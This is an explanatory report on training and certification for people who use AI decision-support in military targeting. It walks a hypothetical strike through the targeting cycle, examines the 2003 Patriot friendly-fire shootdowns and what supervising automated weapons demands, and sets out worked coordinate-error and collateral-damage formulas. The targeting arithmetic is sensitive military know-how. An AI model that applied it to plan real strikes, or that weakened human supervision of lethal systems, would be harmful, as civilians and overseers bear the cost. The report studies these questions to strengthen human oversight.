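# Proficiency requirements for personnel using AI in military targeting and intelligence work

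## Who uses AI in targeting and intelligence, and what proficiency means

Armed forces and intelligence agencies set proficiency requirements for the people who find and assess targets, who must complete training, pass tests and keep up their practice. American doctrine defines targeting as the process of selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to each. It begins well before anyone fires, and the response need not be a weapon. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) includes electronic warfare, cyber operations and attempts to sway a population among the alternatives.

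In targeting and intelligence work, computer-vision models now pick out vehicles in satellite and drone imagery, language models search and condense reports, and other software ranks the aircraft that could carry out a strike. These tools are decision-support systems, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes as computerised tools whose analyses, recommendations and predictions inform a human decision. US forces used one of them, the Maven Smart System, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a research institute in Washington.

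In a March 2026 post quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, wrote, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." This establishes who decides, but there is no single answer to what those people must be able to do, because operators differ so much. An operator is anyone who runs an AI system or acts on its output, from an analyst reading a summary in an office to the crew of a missile battery.

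### One target through six phases

The American armed forces teach targeting as a six-phase process called the joint targeting cycle. A hypothetical example shows who does what. A coastal state has put truck-mounted anti-ship missiles along a strait and keeps one launcher in a shed beside a fishing harbour during the day.

In the first phase, the commander and staff set objectives. The commander wants merchant ships to pass the strait unharmed, so the staff sets the task of neutralising the coastal missile sites. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use almost the same example in a student guide for the Joint Targeting School, and tell students to write objectives with observable, measurable results. During this phase, an all-source analyst, who combines intelligence of every kind, may have a language model condense several hundred reports about the coast and then brief the commander from the summary.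 The analyst has to notice if the summary omits a report that fishermen still use the shed.

Target development and prioritisation come next. A computer-vision model detects a long vehicle outside the shed, and a yellow box appears around it on a Maven screen. An imagery analyst accepts or rejects the label. A targeteer then works out what this launcher contributes to the enemy's missile force. The US Defense Department reserves that title for someone who has completed the required training and who develops and assesses targets. The same targeteer may also measure the exact position of the point a weapon should hit (target coordinate mensuration, or TCM) and estimate, by a set method, the harm a strike would do to civilians and their property (collateral damage estimation, or CDE).

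Two checks follow, which outsiders easily confuse. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, vetting means that the national intelligence community verifies the intelligence behind the target. This check should catch a refrigerated truck that the model has labelled a launcher. Validation means deciding whether the target still matters to the enemy's system and whether an attack would comply with the law of war, for example when a real launcher has moved into a hospital car park. The staff then puts the target on a list, perhaps a restricted one because of the harbour, and ranks it against all the others. The Air Force has since revised this doctrine, and the edition of 1 May 2026 adds requirements on reducing civilian harm, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026).

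During the third phase, capabilities analysis, the targeteer compares ways of stopping the launcher, such as a cruise missile, a small guided bomb or jamming. Maven includes an algorithm that proposes and ranks assets for a strike, and CSIS describes demonstrations in which a user compares assets by time to strike, distance and fuel. The targeteer must recognise when the fastest option carries a warhead too large for a harbour full of boats.

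In the fourth phase, the commander approves the ranked list in whole or in part and assigns forces. Much of the sifting is over by this point. At a demonstration reported by Al-Monitor (2026), a Pentagon official described how Maven turns an observed threat into a targeting workflow, assesses the available assets and presents a commander with options.

The weapon crew, in this case the crew of a strike aircraft, joins during mission planning and force execution. Targeteers brief them and check the coordinates, the fuse settings and the angle at which the bomb should arrive. AI may do more than advise at this stage. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, written for the defence publisher Janes, Rozouvan reports that parts of the software Palantir builds for Maven can run automatically to the point where a human operator approves a target and the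 system connects sensor to weapon.

Combat assessment is the last phase, and its results inform the next round of objectives. An analyst studies video from the weapon and later imagery to judge whether the launcher was destroyed or had already driven away. Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer writing for the Modern War Institute, expects clustering models, which group similar data, to help estimate damage. If the analyst is wrong, ships could sail past a live missile, or a second bomb could be dropped on the harbour unnecessarily.

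The phases overlap in practice, and the Joint Chiefs' guide sets no timetable for them. Deliberate targeting handles targets that staff have time to plan for. If a drone spots the launcher on the road at dawn, too late for the day's plan, the staff turns to dynamic targeting, which handles targets that emerge during operations. Software also combines the roles. In the demonstrations CSIS describes, one user selects a detection, picks a strike asset, orders the strike and watches the result. That user does part of the work of an imagery analyst, a targeteer and a commander's staff, so it is no longer obvious which role's training the job requires.

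### Four levels of consequence

A mistake about the harbour does much more harm at some points in this story than at others. The level of consequence for a use of AI describes how serious the result of a mistake would be and how far anyone could reverse it. Four levels are enough to compare very different systems and jobs.

| Level | Use of AI | Who acts on the output | A mistake in the harbour case |
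|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarising and sorting reports | All-source analyst | The analyst never learns that fishermen use the shed, though the original report is still on file |
| 2 | Detecting objects for intelligence | Imagery analyst | A refrigerated truck enters the database as a launcher until someone looks again |
| 3 | Nominating or vetting a target | Targeteer, vetting staff, commander | The truck goes on a list for attack, and a reviewer or the commander can still remove it |
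| 4 | Engaging with a weapon | Weapon crew and whoever authorises the shot | People die, and nobody can undo it |

This ladder is only for comparison and has no official standing. American doctrine singles out "sensitive" targets, where the likely harm to civilians or the political fallout passes a national threshold, and British directives set out who may approve an operation that puts civilians at risk. Both categories classify the strike, not the part software played in it. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, distinguishes only between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons that can select a target and apply force. That line falls roughly between levels 3 and 4.

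Level 4 covers a wide range of roles. It includes a pilot who releases a bomb on coordinates that software helped to produce, and an air-defence crew whose system can fire by itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Patriot missile system, the Navy's Aegis and the Phalanx gun among weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a human pulling the trigger for each shot. When a weapon operates this way, the crew's task is largely to supervise it and to stop an engagement in time if necessary.

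The level depends only on how a product is used. An analyst can use Maven to sort documents at level 1, and an officer can use it to order a strike at level 4, so a rule that required only "Maven training" would treat jobs with very different stakes the same.

Errors also pass up to higher levels. The mislabelled truck does no harm in a database until a targeteer bases a nomination on it. A lower standard at level 2 is therefore safe only if somebody higher up checks the evidence afresh, and that may not always happen. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that these systems structure the choices before a human enters the process, and that their recommendations are hard to verify independently under time pressure. A commander who is shown three options for hitting the shed may never consider whether it holds a launcher.

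### Proficiency, and the paperwork around it

The U.S. Air Force's *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (Air Force Instruction 14-417, 8 June 2026) defines people as proficient when they can perform tasks "at the minimum acceptable levels of speed, accuracy, and safety." This definition is plain enough to use for every level.

This definition sets a minimum, well short of mastery, and applies to individual tasks. A sergeant may be proficient at measuring coordinates but not at reading radar imagery. The definition gives no figures, so whoever applies it has to decide how fast, how accurate and how safe is enough. Greater speed makes accuracy and safety harder to achieve. Tollast and colleagues mention a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. One desk working around the clock would have under 29 seconds for each target, and ten desks would have less than five minutes. A speed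 standard based on such a goal would leave very little room for an accuracy standard.

Proficiency is what a person can do. Four other terms describe how an institution records, vouches for or preserves it. The Air Force's glossary defines none of them, so their meanings have to be inferred from usage. Suppose the targeteer in the harbour case is new to the job, takes a course and passes its evaluation. Her qualification is the record of that. Certification is a formal decision that she may do a given task on real operations, and it may require more than the course did. Accreditation is approval of the training programme, an organisation or an AI model rather than a person. Proficiency maintenance is the regular practice or retesting that keeps her at the required standard.

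The differences between qualification, certification and proficiency have practical effects. Under U.S. Air Force rules for collateral damage estimation, an analyst who finishes initial training is qualified but not certified, and the qualification never expires. The Air Force still requires targeteers who do these estimates to keep in practice, which makes sense because an analyst can lose proficiency while remaining fully qualified. Someone who is self-taught may also do the task well without being qualified or certified.

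Other writers use these terms more loosely. Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, writes of "certification" for AI weapons before the Pentagon awards a contract, which is accreditation under the definitions above.

### Three skills an operator may need

The most visible skill is operating the software, which includes finding a detection, switching map layers, confirming a label, and passing a target to the next desk. It is also the easiest skill to teach and test, because the correct sequence of clicks stays the same between exercises. An operator who has mastered these steps can still fail to recognize that the system's output is wrong.

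Judging that answer takes knowledge of the subject. The imagery analyst has to know what a missile launcher looks like under a net and how it differs from a refrigerated truck. The targeteer needs to know the vocabulary of targeting as well as the geography. Crifasi, writing for the Modern War Institute, gives the example of "destroy", which in targeting means that the target is physically damaged and also unable to perform its main function for the rest of the mission. A general-purpose language model may miss that second condition. If the targeteer does not know it either, he or she will pass on a plan that damages the launcher but allows it to return to service by evening.

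The third skill is knowing how the system fails, which long experience with the subject does not provide. A veteran imagery analyst knows what a launcher looks like but may not know which harmless vehicles the model tends to mistake for one, or that its training images came mostly from deserts. According to CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making*, AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. CSET also distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interactions, for which good models and direct observations are lacking. An operator might therefore reasonably rely on software to predict a missile's flight path but be much warier of its forecast of where the launcher's crew will drive next.

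People can easily have one of these skills without the others. A short course on a new platform can teach only the first, while an experienced member of the targeting cell may have only the second. How much of each a job requires depends on how serious the consequences are and who else will check the work. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* treats users' capacity for appropriate judgment as part of the central issue, alongside the soundness of the system. Having a person at the approval step does not guarantee that capacity.

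Even an operator with all three skills may fail to use them because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. An analyst who can tell a truck from a launcher may still stop looking once the software draws a yellow box around the object, because the box is usually right and forty more detections are waiting. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that the bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users into obvious errors, and they expect training, design and process to reduce it. CSET's summary of the paper lists the organisation's own choices about doctrine, training and certification among the things that can embed the bias. A unit that ranks its analysts by detections confirmed per hour encourages them to confirm detections without checking.

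The opposite habit, rejecting whatever the software produces, is no better. Calibrated reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and a simple accuracy score measures this badly. Suppose a model labels 100 vehicles as launchers and 95 of them are. An analyst who accepts every label is right 95 times but has added nothing. A second analyst catches four of the five errors but also rejects ten real launchers, so she is right only 89 times, though she lets through one false launcher instead of five. For a rough count of enemy vehicles, at level 2, the first analyst's result is probably more useful. At level 3, where an accepted label may become a nomination for attack, keeping four civilian trucks off the list could well justify rechecking ten real launchers, unless those ten are about to fire on ships. A test for either job has to count false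 acceptances and false rejections separately, and someone has to decide how many of each are acceptable for that job.

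## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the expertise automated weapons demand

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system accepted two false labels from the system and shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard the two aircraft. Both errors occurred at level 4, where mistakes cannot be undone. Patriot classified radar tracks using programmed criteria rather than a model trained on data, but its crews faced the same choice as any operator who must quickly accept or reject a machine's label.

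A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a van from which a small crew controls them. A battalion command post directs several batteries. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only when an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space.

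Patriot operates at much lower altitudes than Safeguard did, in crowded airspace where it is far easier to mistake one object for another. The Army therefore initially told units not to use automatic mode. That changed in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to work through each step of an interception. Patriot's apparent success against the Scuds left the Army "very full of itself", as Hawley puts it, and the Army came to rely on automatic mode.

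### The Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, the Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait as the second of a pair. As it began its descent, its flight profile met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Those criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world.

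The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile heading straight for them. They interrogated the track with the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. They received no answer, had about a minute to decide, and fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet.

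The Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement for self-defence. US Central Command found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry thought that Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the Patriot crew had waited, because the jet's flight path was about to change. But the US Army had taught the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

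Sources disagree about how long the crew had. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at under ten seconds. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, gives three minutes from the false classification to the aircraft's destruction. These figures may measure different intervals. The inquiry's figure of one minute is the best supported, since its members had witness statements from both countries and the aircraft's data recorder. The difference matters for any argument about training because a skilled crew can make one or two checks in a minute but almost none in ten seconds.

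### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, some Patriot units put their launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted a second check before any shot. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April two F/A-18s were near Karbala, flying back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's summary of the incident. One battery mistook an F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told the command post, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that it was itself the target. Each report made the operators more confident in the identification, though nobody had checked it by any other means.

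Accounts of the shot differ. In the Post's version, the command post ordered two missiles launched. In Hawley's version, the tactical director there said, "Bring your launchers to ready," and meant only that the batteries should prepare. They were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired at once. The director either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. According to the official summary quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the command post ordered the battery "to launch status", which is closer to Hawley's account.

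Hawley also writes that electromagnetic interference had created a false ballistic missile track, and that the interceptor, which carries its own seeker, found the F/A-18 instead. According to Central Command's summary, which does not explain the error, the operators mistook the aircraft itself for a missile. Hawley studied the incident for the Army, but he published this account fourteen years later, and outsiders cannot check it against the classified reports. He also writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, whereas Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

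### Two engagements out of eleven

US Patriot units made eleven engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Friendly fire therefore made up 18 percent of engagements, but with so few engagements, that percentage is a poor guide to what would happen in another war.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon, called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, judging eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so. It also counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

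Much of the difficulty arose because friendly flights far outnumbered missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in 4,000 for a missile, it would have raised about ten false alarms, and a crew that believed every alarm would have been wrong more often than right. Trusting the system made sense in a heavy missile attack with few friendly aircraft nearby, but the Board thought the largely automatic way of operating was poorly suited to this war.

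### What the investigators asked for

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory what had led Patriot crews to the 2003 shootdowns. Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed specialists and watched crews train. It recommended that the Army redesign the operators' role so that soldiers really decided when to fire, and that it "re-look the level of expertise" the system required, a phrase taken from the Army's board of inquiry.

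Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, quote that board's blunter view that Patriot was "too lethal" to entrust to "crews trained to such a limited standard." The board also criticised prewar training for emphasising "rote drills" at the expense of judgment.

The crews also did not know that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified aircraft. Hawley found in the records that earlier field tests had revealed the problem. Developers did not fully correct it, and training courses and operating procedures never covered it, so even a veteran with a thousand hours at the console might not have known about it. In the terms of the harbour example, the crews could operate the software but had not been taught how it failed.

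An Army briefing in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) says that tactical control officers, who run the engagement from the van, had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years. Some of the skills they needed to keep track of all the aircraft around them had also atrophied. Their proficiency had not been maintained, and a certificate would not have revealed this.

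The Defense Science Board put more weight on equipment. It listed poor identification, weak links between air-defence systems and an operating philosophy that relied too much on the software. It asked the Pentagon to repair Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, and to give operators more control. It also wanted crews to train on confusing scenarios that included surprises, according to an extract that Hawley and Mares quote from its otherwise classified full report.

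### Why supervising is harder to train for than operating

Hawley's central claim is that automation turns the operator into a supervisor, a job that demands more expertise. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) describe this change in *The Human Side of Automation* using a ten-step scale devised by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At step one the computer offers no help, and at step ten it ignores the operator. Patriot's semi-automatic mode corresponds roughly to step five, at which the computer acts if the operator approves. Its automatic mode is close to step six, at which the operator has a limited time to veto, so a shot that would need approval in semi-automatic mode goes ahead if the operator does nothing.

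A supervisor has to stay alert while almost nothing happens, which people are bad at. Vane described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." When something goes wrong, a supervisor who has not been directing the engagement must first work out what is happening, and may run out of time before doing so.

The operator's role also contains a contradiction, which Hawley's team calls a Catch-22. Designers automate a task because they think software does it better than people, but they keep a person there to overrule the software when it errs. To do that, the operator needs to understand the air battle and the software's logic well enough to recognise the exceptional case.

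Automation makes such understanding harder to acquire. With a manual system, a novice starts with easy engagements and moves on to hard ones. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, point out that an automated system may handle the easy engagements and leave the novice little to practise on. They ask whether crews should first learn on less automated equipment, but leave the question open.

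Hawley and his colleagues distinguish two kinds of skill. Routine expertise is reliable performance in situations that are what they appear to be. Crews need it and build it through drill. Adaptive expertise is the ability to notice that a situation does not fit the routine, stop following the drill and work out what to do. It depends on a good mental model, an understanding of how the system works that lets the operator predict what it will do next.

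The theory behind this is the psychologist Gary Klein's account of decisions under time pressure. Experts recognise a pattern from experience and imagine the likely result of the usual response; they seldom list options and score them. A crew that has drilled only on missile attacks has one pattern for a symbol coming straight at it, while a crew with wider experience might also recognise a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder returning to land. How far practice with one surprise helps with a different one is a question about transfer of skill, and Hawley and Mares caution that simply adding the 2003 incidents to the syllabus would not be enough.

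### Certified crews and proficient crews

A Patriot battalion certified its crews through a series of graded exercises called tables. Hawley and Mares describe one battalion that required soldiers to pass Table VIII within 180 days of arrival and Table XII, the last level, within 270. Table VIII was the Army's entry standard for a crew and the "limited standard" that the board of inquiry meant. People in the air-defence branch told the researchers that it amounted to a learner's permit.

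Hawley and Mares tell commanders not to equate certification with qualification, but by "qualified" they mean roughly what the Air Force calls proficient. They criticize the Army for certifying crews for combat when those crews were proficient only in ordinary cases.

Hawley and colleagues support this with a rule of thumb from the psychologist Donald Norman, who holds that it takes at least 5,000 hours of practice to become a beginning expert in a complex activity. Even if the 19 weeks of an enlisted operator's earlier schooling count, a soldier would have to practise for more than twelve hours every day to reach that level by the 270-day mark. They also compared how long different organisations took to prepare people for similar work.

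| Job | Time from start of training to full duty |
|---|---|
| US Patriot tactical control officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted control assistant | About 9 months, with over half the initial course spent on maintenance |
| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | At least 31 months, including service in a unit |
| US en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months |

Israeli operators also took periodic hands-on exams after certification, and anyone who failed came off alert duty automatically.

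The comparison shows that the US Army prepared its crews unusually quickly, but not how much time is enough. Hawley's team does not say that the Israelis or the controllers have the right answer. The report gives no error rates for Israeli crews, so it does not show whether their extra two years prevented mistakes. Norman's figure is not based on missile crews, and other researchers say expertise requires 10,000 hours.

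### The training Hawley proposed

Hawley and colleagues wanted "deliberate practice" rather than more hours of the same drill. In deliberate practice, trainees work through carefully written scenarios under an expert who tells them at once what they did wrong and why. They found that much training in Patriot units was closer to free play, with little supervision. A scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognise it and start responding to the exercise instead of the air battle.

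The team also wanted examiners to test the whole job, using benchmark scenarios of known difficulty, because a trainee could pass every separate task on a checklist and still be "clueless" about how to fight an air battle. Crews would first prove themselves in ordinary cases, then train together on ambiguous ones in which they were allowed to fail. New operators would serve a long apprenticeship, and the Army might give them a career path like that of its warrant officer pilots, who keep flying instead of moving on to staff jobs.

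Under the syllabus, operators would also learn how reliable the software was, why it failed and which conditions made failure more likely, so that they could trust it in some situations and check it in others. This is what others call calibrated reliance. Hawley's team admitted that even well-prepared operators might be unable to make such distinctions, and called for experiments.

### What better training could not have repaired

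The British inquiry found that crew training was only one of many factors that contributed to the Tornado's loss. Several others concerned equipment or planning. The table lists the main technical causes of both shootdowns and what a better-trained crew might have done about them.

| Cause | Repair that does not depend on the crew's skill | What a skilled crew might have done |
|---|---|---|
| The Tornado's IFF did not answer, probably after a power failure that its cockpit did not display | A cockpit warning for every type of failure, and a live check after take-off | Treat silence as weak evidence of an enemy |
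| The battery had no codes for Mode 1, a simpler form of IFF | Deliver and load the codes | Recognise that one means of identification was missing |
| The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad | Fit them to the weapons Iraq was known to have | Question whether the label made sense in Iraq |
| The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US | Restrict the battery's authority to fire until it arrives | Ask the neighbouring battery by radio, if time allowed |
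| Patriot showed a missile track near Karbala where there was no missile | Correct the interference and the tracking software | Doubt that two matching reports were independent |
| An order to make launchers ready caused a launch | Require explicit consent for each shot | Remember which mode the system was in |

The equipment explanation is very strong for the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence says that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the false classification and the engagement, so the same crew with the same training would not have fired if the transponder had worked. Better training could only have made the crew more likely to wait, and waiting could have killed them if the symbol had represented a real anti-radiation missile. The battery also lacked the wider air picture that the inquiry thought would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft, and expertise could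 not have supplied that data.

Gaps in training come closer to explaining the F/A-18's loss, at least in Hawley's account. A tactical director who thoroughly understood the automatic mode would have known what the order would do. But even an expert might forget, and a control that requires consent for each shot would protect against that mistake too.

The crews' skill was still relevant. Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the campaign, so even very rare faults would have reached some crew eventually, and Hawley's argument holds for those cases. It explains these three deaths less well, because repairs to equipment and procedures could have removed several of the conditions that put the crews in such a difficult position. The Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 had performed badly in many exercises before the war and that nobody had fixed it.

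### The comparison with Aegis

The Navy had a similar shootdown in 1988, when the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which carried the Aegis air-defence system, destroyed an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Hawley and Mares report the conclusions of the more than ten years of research that followed: good decisions depend on understanding the situation, better displays cannot give marginally skilled operators that understanding, and Aegis training must teach adaptive decision-making and develop whole teams as well as individuals. The Army's board criticised Patriot in much the same way after the 2003 shootdowns.

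Kahn and colleagues also compared the two systems in their CSET study of automation bias. They judged that the Army's approach to Patriot relied more on the system, while the Navy's approach to Aegis relied more on the human.

An Aegis ship also has a combat information centre with a sizeable team, while a few people in a van ran Patriot's engagements. After 2003 the Army tested a larger fire coordination centre for Patriot battalions, which Hawley likens to the one on Aegis cruisers. The branch had implicitly accepted that two people in a van were no longer enough. If Aegis crews do make better decisions, their numbers and their view of the battle may explain it as well as their training does. The Navy's approach does not rule out the same error either, since the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024.

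### What the Army had changed by 2017

The Army made its quickest changes to authority and equipment. After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' permission to fire without its approval, even in self-defence. That removed the immediate danger but also took Patriot out of action, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a unit can get approval. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles. The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires the operator to consent to each engagement. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, describes it as a step back from fully automatic operation.

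Training proved harder to reform. A battalion spent late 2005 and much of 2006 preparing to test new Patriot software meant to correct the faults seen in the war. Its soldiers completed the scheduled training events but did not meet the performance goals. During the test, Hawley saw friendly-fire engagements, and the conditions that lead to them, recur all too often. Because the crews had not mastered the software, the test could not cleanly separate its faults from the effects of poor preparation.

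Hawley's team then built a demonstration course with the Air Defense School, using expert instructors, and tried it on soldiers from an operational unit. Hawley reports positive results but gives no figures in the article. Units gained access to the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which he considered more important. Its personnel system also kept moving people out of crews before they became good at the job. By 2011 the Pentagon's director of operational testing was saying that operating Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

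In 2017 Hawley credited the Army with accepting that the system could be wrong. The Army had added oversight to the chain of command, put incidents like those of 2003 into training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But courses were not much longer, and operators still left the role too soon. In tests of later software, crews still had incidents like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script. These observations are the best evidence for Hawley's distinction between routine and adaptive expertise, but they come from Hawley himself, without published rates. They end in January 2017, so they do not show how well Patriot crews train in 2026.

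By then he was less sure that training could solve the problem. He wrote that he no longer knew what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon, and that it might be unreasonable to expect reliable supervision. Officials had long met the requirement for "positive human control" with little more than "a warm body" at the console. He compared that requirement to Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, now Directive 3000.09. He still favoured automatic fire against a mass missile attack, where an operator who hesitated could be as dangerous as one who trusted the system too readily.

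Other armies have also considered how long people should stay in the job. The article on The Cove looks ahead to Australia's introduction of NASAMS, an air-defence system with similar automation. It argues that crews should learn why the system recommends a shot and when to refuse it, and that the usual postings would probably be too short for this. It proposes the career model of Australian Army aviation as a starting point.

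## The certificates US targeting analysts already need

The US armed forces test targeting analysts individually, whereas the Army certified Patriot soldiers as crews, through graded drills. The analysts' tests mainly cover measuring the point a weapon should hit (TCM) and estimating the harm to civilians (CDE). In its June 2026 instruction on unit-level targeting, the US Air Force lists TCM and CDE as the only two targeting programmes it governs through a service-wide concept of operations.

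The Army requires certificates for nearly the same work. Sorrell's *Modernizing Army Target Development* describes the training for each step. An analyst who establishes what a target is and what it does for the enemy, a step called intermediate target development, needs no certificate. A soldier who matches weapons to targets doesn't need one either, and the Army's 40-hour course only familiarises soldiers with that work. A soldier who measures aimpoints for permanent target files needs a certificate, and each theatre sets its own certification for collateral damage estimates. The Army also offers a certificate in intermediate target development, described in the Army Multi-Domain Targeting Center's *Joint Intermediate Targeting Development Certification (JITD)*, but Sorrell lists that course as recommended training.

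### Measuring the point

A satellite-guided bomb flies to the coordinates stored in its memory, regardless of what is there. According to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998), coordinates once served only as a cue to bring a weapon system into the right area. By 1998 they had become a major component of a weapon's accuracy, and a badly located target required extra warheads and sorties.

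To measure the launcher shed from the harbour example, an analyst would typically find the same corner of its roof in two overlapping images taken from different angles. Software uses the two views to calculate the corner's latitude, longitude and height. Height matters because a bomb comes down at a slant. If it dives at 45 degrees and the recorded height is wrong by ten metres, it lands ten metres from the intended spot. At 30 degrees, the same error puts it about 17 metres away.

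The analyst's error adds to the weapon's own. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) expresses each as the radius of a circle that covers 90 percent of cases, and combines them like this:

total error = √(delivery error² + target location error²)

If a bomb's delivery error and the location error are both 5 metres, the total error is about 7 metres. If a careless measurement raises the location error to 20 metres, the total rises to almost 21, and even a bomb with no delivery error would reduce it only to 20. The mistake also makes the collateral damage estimate wrong, because the official tables of weapon effects already include an assumed total error. An analyst who uses them will draw the danger zone too small or around the wrong spot.

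In December 2006, the Air Force put one of its groups in charge of training and certifying people in this work, according to *CTIG ensures missiles hit their mark* (Olson, 2009). By March 2009 there was also a joint policy, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Coordinate Mensuration Certification and Program Accreditation* (2009).

An Air Force analyst now goes through initial training and then on-the-job training. Certification is a separate step under national standards, and the Air Force has a team of civilian instructors and certifiers at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. Marines follow a similar route. According to MOS Roadmap's *0245*, a guide to the target mensuration analyst job, nobody can waive the certification, and a team sponsored by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) certifies both the individual and the work centre.

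Analysts then maintain their proficiency through practice. The Air Force accepts measuring points for real operations, local training points, or points from a dataset kept for this purpose. Its instruction sets no pass mark, maximum error in metres or interval between tests. It refers units to the joint rules, last revised in 2022, and the national standards of December 2023 for details.

In the Army, "certified" can mean two different things. The Army Multi-Domain Targeting Center's *Target Mensuration Only (TMO)* describes a 40-hour course, accredited by the NGA and open to ranks from private to lieutenant colonel. Graduates are certified to supply coordinates for tactical operations when the coordinates don't need to be stored in a joint database. Analysts who produce permanent target materials take an 80-hour qualification course and must then be certified separately. In the kind of unit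 the Field Artillery Professional Bulletin describes, a geospatial warrant officer nominates them for certification and responds to quality reviews of the unit's aimpoints.

The shorter course therefore prepares analysts for the faster work, where a coordinate may go to a weapon soon after someone measures it. If the length of training matched the consequences of the work, that course would be at least as long as the other. Part of the difference arises because the longer course also teaches analysts to produce target graphics.

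### Estimating the harm

The Joint Chiefs reduce collateral damage estimation to five questions. Has somebody positively identified the target? Are any protected people or objects within range of the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon or method of attack spare them? If not, how many civilians would the attack probably hurt? Is that harm excessive compared with the expected military advantage, so that a higher commander has to decide?

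The analyst works on the second and third questions with circles. Each weapon has a hazard distance in an official table, and the analyst draws it around the target. If the circle contains no civilian object, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the analyst moves up a level, of which there are five. Level 1 uses a single radius large enough for almost any conventional American weapon. Later levels use the radius of a particular weapon and add restrictions, such as a delayed fuse that makes a bomb explode underground or inside the target so that earth or walls absorb the fragments. (These five levels are steps in a calculation and have nothing to do with the four levels of consequence.)

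At the fifth level the analyst counts people, using this formula:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

Suppose a building next to the harbour shed has 1,500 square feet of floor, and 35 percent of it, or 525 square feet, lies inside the circle. If the command's table assumes eight people per 1,000 square feet by day, that area holds 4.2 people. If the building touches only the outer half of the circle, the analyst multiplies 4.2 by a factor of 0.25 to get 1.05, then rounds up to two casualties. In the inner half the factor is 1, so the estimate is five.

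Suppose the analyst has mistaken a restaurant for a warehouse, and the right density was 40. The arithmetic was correct, but the estimates should have been six and 21. An estimate that is too low can let a commander approve a strike that the rules of engagement reserve for somebody more senior. One that is too high can delay a lawful strike, or lead the aircrew to choose a weapon or an approach that puts them in more danger.

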